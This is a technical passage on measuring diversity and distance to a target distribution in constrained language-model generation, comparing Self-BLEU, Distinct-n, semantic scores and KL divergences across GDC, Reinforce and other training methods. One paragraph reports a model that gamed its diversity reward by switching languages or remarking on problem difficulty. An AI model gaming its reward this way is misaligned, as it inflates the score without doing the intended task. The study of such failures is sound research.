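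Real constraints usually make texts more alike. If every text must contain "amazing", they all share at least that word, and biographies of athletes share the vocabulary of sport. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports a Self-BLEU-4 of 0.020 for user queries about financial advice and 0.011 for the other group in the dataset. It attributes the difference to terms such as "risk tolerance" that necessarily recur.

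A target can also be more diverse than the base model. Khalifa and colleagues' biography model wrote about women 7.4% of the time. If we count the rest of its biographies as being about men, two of them had an 86% chance of being about people of the same gender. Under the target, where half the biographies are about women, the chance is 50%. Whether the target is more or less diverse than the base model depends on the constraint, so we have to measure the target's score.

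For a pointwise constraint, this takes three steps:

1. Draw exact samples from the target by rejection sampling, without truncating the base model.
2. Compute the diversity score on a batch of them. Use the same number of texts, maximum length, tokenization and code as for the generator.
3. Repeat this on further batches to see how much the score varies by chance.

Khalifa and colleagues obtained 4,600 "amazing" texts by rejection sampling, enough for two batches of 2,048, their usual evaluation size. They computed their diversity scores on texts sampled with top-p truncation, which tends to lower diversity, so a comparison with the target's score would also need untruncated texts from the generator.

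For a distributional constraint, the base model's texts carry the same unequal weights w(x) as in the fitting of λ. Within-text Distinct-n is a property of one text, so its target value is simply the weighted average over the base model's texts. Self-BLEU over pairs needs one weight for each text in the pair:

Σ wᵢwⱼ BLEU(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different texts. Pooled Distinct-n and the original Self-BLEU depend on the whole set at once, so they require an actual sample from the target. For the biographies, rejection sampling turns 20,000 draws into about 2,960 usable texts, enough for one batch.

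Sampling the weighted texts with replacement can produce a sample of any size, but it creates copies. In the experiment on scientists, only about 18 biographies of women and 220 of men have non-negligible weight, so a sample of 2,048 texts would contain each of the women's about 57 times and each of the men's about five times. Nearly every text would have an exact copy, and Self-BLEU would be close to 1 whatever the texts were like.

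A generator can match the target's score by coincidence. If it often violates the constraint, the invalid texts add variety, which may offset the variety it loses by repeating itself among the valid ones. Under a pointwise constraint, filtering out the invalid texts before scoring removes this source of coincidental matches.

### Tests against controlled diversity and human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested whether diversity scores respond to changes in diversity that the experimenter controls. They included a score similar to Self-BLEU, based on n-gram overlap between pairs of texts, but not Self-BLEU itself.

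In one test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Across three tasks, Distinct-n had a rank correlation with temperature of 0.76 to 0.91, higher than the 0.69 to 0.81 for human diversity ratings.

In the second test, crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as varied as possible. They then rephrased one response five times, giving a set with varied wording but a single meaning. The table shows the percentage of sets that each score classified correctly using the best possible threshold. Guessing would achieve 50%.

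| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| N-gram overlap between pairs | 77% | 66% | 67% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Distinct-n therefore measures variety of wording well but variety of content poorly. Sentence embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, did nearly as well as people on two of the three tasks.

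Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Tevet and Berant found in pilot experiments that people gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets of texts. They therefore had raters judge quality first, then told them to ignore it when rating diversity.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) points out that lower temperatures give better but less varied texts, so comparing models at one temperature can mislead. It proposes comparing them over a range of temperatures. In the paper's experiments, this comparison showed that ordinary language models had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than models trained adversarially against a classifier.

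A developer can use such a temperature sweep to choose a model, but not to determine which model is closer to a target. Each temperature defines a different distribution, and adjusting it can often make Self-BLEU equal the target's value. However, that adjustment might move the generator further from the target in other respects.

Shaib and colleagues compared the scores with one another. Scores based on counting different words or n-grams correlated strongly with text length and with the compression ratio, so reporting several of them adds little. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with both, and they recommend reporting it together with compression ratios, a count of long repeated n-grams, and the average text length. The weak correlation shows that Self-BLEU contains different information, but they did not compare the scores with human judgements, so it does not show that the information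 is correct.

### Measuring variety of meaning

Recent work increasingly measures meaning directly. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the most common method in language research is the mean pairwise distance between text embeddings. It also notes that few researchers have tested such measures systematically, because human judgements are expensive and only feasible for small sets. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) therefore uses a language model as the judge, with separate ratings for form and content. This scales better, but the judge's reliability is itself open to doubt.

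Other measures group texts by meaning. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier to decide whether two answers are functionally equivalent, then divides the number of groups by the number of answers. This ratio, the Distinct Score, is easily confused with Distinct-n. It also depends on sample size. A generator with five different ideas can score at most 0.5 on ten answers and 0.05 on a hundred.

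Semantic entropy instead measures how evenly the texts are spread over the groups. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between semantic entropy and other diversity scores varied between models and datasets. The paper attributes this to the older scores mostly capturing wording. That fits Tevet and Berant's results, but unreliable grouping of the texts would also make the correlations vary.

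Stronger evidence comes from training, where a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the score it is rewarded for. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewarded models for both quality and diversity, measuring diversity with a classifier of meaning or by counting distinct four-word sequences. The two versions reached similar quality, but the one that counted sequences did much worse on a benchmark of semantic variety. In mathematics, it also did worse than training without any diversity reward. The model often raised its count by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

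No single semantic measure has become standard. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports four scores for 16 models on 15 tasks: embedding distance, EAD, a measure of whether outputs contradict one another, and the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different meanings among 16 outputs. The paper omits the contradiction measure for code, where it has no clear meaning.

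*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic diversity, which is variation within the texts themselves, from extrinsic diversity, which involves an outside reference. The semantic scores are intrinsic, like Distinct-n and Self-BLEU, so they must also be compared with the target's own value. For example, a generator required to write only about sports should have a smaller spread of meanings than its base model. Mean embedding distance is an average over pairs, so the weighted formula for pairwise Self-BLEU also works for it. Scores that count groups of meanings need an actual sample from the target, of the same size as the generator's.

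## Do the measures agree when applied to the same models?

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) applies most of these measures to the same set of models, so we can compare the measures directly. The study uses the small GPT-2 and 40-token texts. It is out of date as a guide to how well constrained training works, but the relations between the measures do not depend on model size.

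### Ten tasks and four training methods

Six tasks have a pointwise constraint, which every text must satisfy. Depending on the task, the text must contain "amazing", contain "WikiLeaks", contain a word from a list about science, contain a word from a list about politics, be classified as positive, or be classified as negative. The other four tasks use a GPT-2 fine-tuned on biographies. In one, half of the texts must mention a woman, and in another, 25% must be on each of four topics. In the two hybrid tasks, half of the texts must mention a woman and all must be on one topic, which is sports in one task and science in the other.

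The study compares four training methods:

- Reinforce maximizes the share of texts that meet the constraint and nothing else.
- Ziegler, named after the lead author of a 2019 paper that used it for language models, maximizes the same share minus a penalty for diverging from the base model. It adjusts the penalty during training to steer the divergence towards a chosen value, here 6.0 nats.
- GDC is the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which trains the generator towards the target distribution.
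- GDC++ is GDC with Korbak and colleagues' change to the importance weights, which makes the updates less noisy.

The last four tasks include only GDC and GDC++, because Reinforce and Ziegler score one text at a time and cannot express a requirement such as "half of the texts". A run used about 2.3 million texts and took five days on two V100 processors. The results have no error bars, but Korbak and colleagues state that variation between random seeds was negligible.

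| Pointwise task | Model | Rate | Forward KL | KL(π‖a) | Self-BLEU-5 | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | Base model | 0.00 | 6.02 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| | Reinforce | 1.00 | 134.31 | 78.39 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| | Ziegler | 0.82 | 4.56 | 5.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | GDC | 0.65 | 2.57 | 5.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | GDC++ | 0.69 | 2.10 | 4.74 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
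| "WikiLeaks" | Base model | 0.00 | 8.54 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| | Reinforce | 1.00 | 8.00 | 117.24 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| | Ziegler | 0.68 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| | GDC | 0.75 | 3.22 | 7.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| | GDC++ | 0.77 | 2.21 | 7.53 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Science list | Base model | 0.06 | 2.79 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| | Reinforce | 1.00 | 140.02 | 66.68 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
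| | Ziegler | 1.00 | 6.1 | 5.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | GDC | 0.52 | 2.27 | 2.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | GDC++ | 0.54 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Politics list | Base model | 0.07 | 2.65 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| | Reinforce | 1.00 | 263.79 | 65.06 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| | Ziegler | 1.00 | 8.46 | 5.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| | GDC | 0.58 | 2.70 | 2.49 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
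| | GDC++ | 0.49 | 2.01 | 1.35 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Positive sentiment | Base model | 0.17 | 2.06 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| | Reinforce | 1.00 | 153.75 | 80.07 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| | Ziegler | 0.98 | 5.70 | 5.98 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| | GDC | 0.59 | 1.68 | 1.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | GDC++ | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Negative sentiment | Base model | 0.13 | 2.14 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
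| | Reinforce | 1.00 | 88.48 | 70.38 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| | Ziegler | 0.95 | 6.12 | 6.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| | GDC | 0.52 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | GDC++ | 0.51 | 1.66 | 1.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

For the remaining tasks, the first number is apparently a rescaled average rather than a raw share. To plot the same experiments, Korbak and colleagues mapped each moment onto a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the constraints, and the values below are consistent with that calculation.

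| Distributional task | Model | Control score | Forward KL | KL(π‖a) | Self-BLEU-5 | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women | Base model | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | GDC | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| | GDC++ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Four topics | Base model | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | GDC | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
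| | GDC++ | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Half women, all sports | Base model | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | GDC | 0.87 | 0.24 | 2.65 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| | GDC++ | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Half women, all science | Base model | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | GDC | 0.68 | 1.52 | 3.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | GDC++ | 0.70 | 1.41 | 3.83 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

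On the pointwise tasks, the satisfaction rate and the forward KL rank the trained models in nearly opposite orders. Reinforce has the highest satisfaction rate on all six tasks, and Ziegler comes second on five. By forward KL, GDC++ is the closest to the target on five tasks, and Ziegler is further from the target than the untrained base model on four. Distinct-1 scores for Ziegler, GDC and GDC++ are all between 0.84 and 0.88. Self-BLEU-5 ranks the trained models in mostly the same order as the forward KL, but the base model always scores best because Self-BLEU-5 doesn't measure whether the text meets the constraint.

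### Which forward KL values are possible?

The forward KL is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, so its column needs checking first. For the base model, it should equal −log of the satisfaction rate. It nearly does for the science list (2.79 nats against −log 0.06 = 2.81) and the politics list (2.65 against 2.66). For positive sentiment, the table gives 2.06 nats, which corresponds to a satisfaction rate of 12.7% rather than 17%. If both numbers come from batches of 512 texts, the gap is about two standard errors, so it could be chance.

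The rates for the two single words round to zero, but we can use the divergence from the base model instead. The paper lists "WikiLeaks" as occurring in about one text in 100,000, while a forward KL of 8.54 nats implies one in 5,100. The word appears in 77% of GDC++'s texts. Reaching 77% requires a divergence from the base model of at least 8.3 nats if the listed frequency is right, and at least 6.0 nats if the implied one is. The table gives 7.53 nats, which rules out the listed frequency. The same calculation also rules out the one in 10,000 listed for "amazing". The base model's forward KL values are therefore more credible than the listed frequencies, at least for these two words.

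Three other entries cannot be right:

- Ziegler on "WikiLeaks" has a forward KL of 0.00 at a rate of 0.68. By the bound −log s, it must be at least 0.39 nats.
- The base model on the hybrid science task also has 0.00, which would mean that it already was the target. Khalifa and colleagues found that only 1.2% of this model's biographies were about scientists, which puts the minimum at 4.4 nats.
- The base model on the hybrid sports task has 0.20. With the 17.5% share that Khalifa and colleagues found for sports, the minimum is 1.7 nats.

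The shares for the hybrid tasks come from truncated samples, but a more generous calculation leads to the same conclusion. Even if the topic accounted for the base model's entire control score and the fitted target let 10% of texts miss the topic, the forward KL would be at least 0.45 nats for sports and 1.2 nats for science.

A fourth entry, Reinforce's forward KL of 8.00 on "WikiLeaks", is possible but hard to believe. It is slightly better than the base model's, although Reinforce's values on the other five tasks range from 88 to 264. One possible explanation is that the batch contained no text with the word, in which case the weighted sum in the printed formula is zero and only −log Z remains, regardless of the generator. The word appears in one base-model text in 5,100, so about 90% of batches of 512 base-model texts don't contain it.

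The paper does not show whether the zeros are failed estimates or missing values that the software stored as zero. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), does not clarify this because it reprints the formulas and training curves but not this table.

These errors affect one of the paper's conclusions. According to the table's caption, GDC++ ends closer to the target than GDC on all ten tasks, but the printed values support this on only nine. On the hybrid sports task, GDC has 0.24 and GDC++ has 0.87. The base model's value for that task is impossible, so neither of these values is good evidence. The table does support the caption's other claims, that GDC++ has a better control score on seven tasks and a lower divergence from the base model on all ten.

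### A perfect rate and a worse divergence

On the science list, Ziegler raises the satisfaction rate from 0.06 to 1.00, but the forward KL worsens from 2.79 to 6.1 nats. The penalty setting is probably the cause. The method weakens the penalty while the divergence from the base model is below a chosen value of 6.0 nats, so the model can keep moving away from the base model after nearly all its texts meet the constraint. Meeting the science constraint requires a divergence of only 2.79 nats, but Ziegler's divergence is between 5.88 and 6.03 nats on all six tasks.

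If Ziegler never violates the constraint, its reverse KL is 5.88 − 2.79, or about 3.1 nats, by the Pythagorean identity. That is half its forward KL, which suggests that the model gives some of the target's texts far too little probability. Distinct-1 stays at 0.86 because a model can give some kinds of text too little probability without making the others repetitive. Self-BLEU-5 rises from 0.81 to 0.90, so the texts have become more alike, but the study did not measure the target's own score. That would have been easy, since one base-model text in 16 meets this constraint.

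The same setting has the opposite effect on "WikiLeaks". A generator needs a divergence of 8.54 nats to always use that word. With 6.0 nats, it can use the word in at most about 77% of its texts, and Ziegler reached 68%. A low rate and a high forward KL can both result from a penalty that ignores how rare the constraint is.

On the politics list, constraint satisfaction rate and divergence rank GDC and GDC++ differently, even though both methods train towards the target. GDC meets the constraint more often (58% against 49%), but its forward KL is higher (2.70 against 2.01) and no better than the base model's. Separating the term −log s from the forward KL shows why.

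| Politics list | Due to violations, −log s | Due to wrong proportions among acceptable texts | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| GDC | 0.54 | 2.16 | 2.70 |
| GDC++ | 0.71 | 1.30 | 2.01 |

GDC removed about 2.1 nats of error by producing texts about politics more often, but added about as much by distorting the texts. Filtering GDC's output would leave the 2.16 nats of error from distortion in place. Filtering the base model's output would give the exact target and take about 14 draws per text, so it is both the simplest and the most accurate method for a constraint this common.

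### Varied texts that are far from the target

On negative sentiment, Reinforce has a Distinct-2 of 0.96, higher than the base model's 0.94, and a Distinct-1 of 0.83, only slightly lower than the base model's. However, its forward KL is 88 nats. Over 40 tokens, that means it gives each token of an ordinary negative text, on average, about a ninth of the probability the base model gives it. Distinct-n cannot reflect this change because it measures only the repetition of words and phrases within a text.

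On the science list, Reinforce has a Distinct-1 of 0.29, so there it does repeat words within its texts. For "amazing", the printed samples are mostly strings of "amazing", "so" and "which", and each sample occurs only once. Reinforce rewards only meeting the constraint, so the form of the collapse varies from task to task. Korbak and colleagues use repetition within texts to identify degenerate runs, which they exclude from their comparison of methods. The negative-sentiment run looks healthy by that criterion. Its Self-BLEU-5 does rise, from 0.82 to 0.93, because the texts share phrases with one another. Its divergence from the base model is 70 nats, which clearly shows that something is wrong.

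### Better moments and a worse divergence

When the task is to write half of the biographies about women, GDC improves the control score from 0.19 to 0.80, but its forward KL rises from 0.39 to 0.74 nats. Both can happen because the forward KL is the sum of two parts. If we split the biographies into those that mention a woman and those that don't, one part measures error in the shares of the two groups, and the other measures error in the proportions within each group. The target keeps the base model's proportions within each group, so all of the base model's 0.39 nats come from generating too few biographies that mention a woman.

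GDC corrected most of the error in the shares, so nearly all of its 0.74 nats must come from changes to the biographies within each group. It may have matched the fitted target's share almost exactly. If the control score is the share of women divided by the requested 50%, a score of 0.80 means 40% women. The fitted target may also have been near 40%, because the search for λ could stop there. If the base model's share is the 7.4% that Khalifa and colleagues measured, a 40% target gives a forward KL of 0.41 nats, close to the 0.39 in the table, while a 50% target would give 0.65.

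Under these assumptions we can also compare the reverse KL, which the study does not report. It is about 0.3 nats for the base model, GDC and GDC++. Training therefore corrected the shares but did not bring the whole distribution much closer to the target by either divergence. The requirement was so mild that there was little to gain, and the side effects of training offset that small gain. For "amazing", the base model starts 6.02 nats from the target, so GDC++ could distort its texts somewhat and still end much closer, at 2.10 nats.

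### Larger models

A rule-based sampler that Kim and colleagues tested on Gemma-2B in 2024 shows even more clearly that a generator can always satisfy the constraint without being close to the target distribution. It samples 29 tokens from the base model and, if "amazing" has not appeared by then, forces it as the thirtieth. Every text contains the word, yet the forward KL is 6.06 nats, almost the same as the base model's 6.07, because a typical target text has the word before the end and the sampler produces such texts exactly as rarely as the base model does. The best of the trained and filtered generators has a forward KL of 0.63 nats.

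In the same experiments, Self-BLEU and the forward KL can agree if researchers also measure the target's Self-BLEU. Kim and colleagues drew about a million texts from the base model and kept the roughly 2,300 that contained the word, which are exact samples from the target. The target's Self-BLEU-5 is 0.032, compared with 0.040 for the filtered generator trained towards the target and 0.156 for the prompted and filtered model. The forward KL ranks the two generators in the same order. In a second task, stories that must end happily, the trained generator's texts are slightly less similar to one another in meaning than the target's (0.868 against 0.876), which would count as an improvement under the usual rule that lower is better.

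Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) compare training methods in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, using a seven-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs software can check automatically. The target for each problem is the base model restricted to correct proofs. They drew 256 proofs for each of 200 test problems. Pass@1 is the average share of correct proofs, so it is a satisfaction rate, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof. The last column shows how varied the theorems cited in the proofs are.

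| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of cited theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Forward KL (α = 0) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| In between (α = 0.9) | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Almost reverse KL (α = 0.999) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The parameter α selects a divergence from a family that ranges from the forward KL to the reverse KL. As with GPT-2, a higher satisfaction rate comes with less breadth in the output. GRPO raises the average share of correct proofs by almost 15 percentage points but solves 11 fewer problems.

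Such losses raise the forward KL sharply. If the share of correct proofs for one problem rises from 50% to 100%, the minimum forward KL for that problem falls by 0.7 nats. If the share for another problem falls from 10% to 0.1%, its minimum rises by 4.6 nats, enough to cancel six or seven such gains. The first change moves the average rate of correct proofs five times as much as the second.

Kruszewski and colleagues do not report a divergence from the target, although they had most of what they needed to estimate one. On average, about 140 of the base model's 256 proofs per problem are correct, and these are almost exact samples from the target (the sampling cut off the least likely 1% of tokens). They could also have used these proofs to estimate the target's entropy, which may be lower than the base model's 4.14 because that figure includes failed attempts.

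They attribute the loss of breadth to reinforcement learning's implicit use of the reverse KL. The results for α fit this explanation, but those for GRPO fit it less well. The GRPO version that lost the most breadth had no KL penalty, so it was not minimizing a reverse KL from any target. The version with a penalty was minimizing one, yet it kept its breadth. That may be because it learned less in the same number of steps, as it also improved the rate much less.

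They also measured perplexity, which reflects how improbable the tokens are on average under the base model. On the one problem they examined, the GRPO model produced the same proof 16 times, yet its perplexity was very similar to that of the other models, because repeating a likely proof keeps perplexity low. Self-BLEU would have been 1, showing the collapse. KL(π‖a) would also have shown it, because it compares the generator's probability for the proof, which is close to 1, with the base model's.

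### Which measure detects which failure

The following table assumes a pointwise constraint in every row but the last, and a generator that meets the constraint except where noted. It also assumes that both KL divergences from the target are estimated using texts or a value of Z from outside the generator's own samples. Estimates based only on those samples can miss repeated and omitted texts entirely.

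| Failure | Rate or moment | Forward KL | Reverse KL | KL(π‖a) | Distinct-n within texts | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the constraint (base model) | Yes | Yes | Infinite | No, gives the best score | No | No |
| Violates the constraint in 1% of texts | Yes, with enough texts | Barely, 0.01 nats | Infinite | No | No | No |
| Writes one text over and over | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
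| Repeats words within each text (Reinforce, science list) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Writes varied but unnatural texts (random words) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, gives a high score | No, gives a low score |
| Omits half of the target | No | Yes | Weakly, 0.69 nats | Weakly, 0.69 nats above the minimum | No | Sometimes, if the target's score is known |
| Has the right shares but distorts the texts in each group (GDC, half women) | No | Yes | Yes | Only as an excess over the minimum | Rarely | Rarely |
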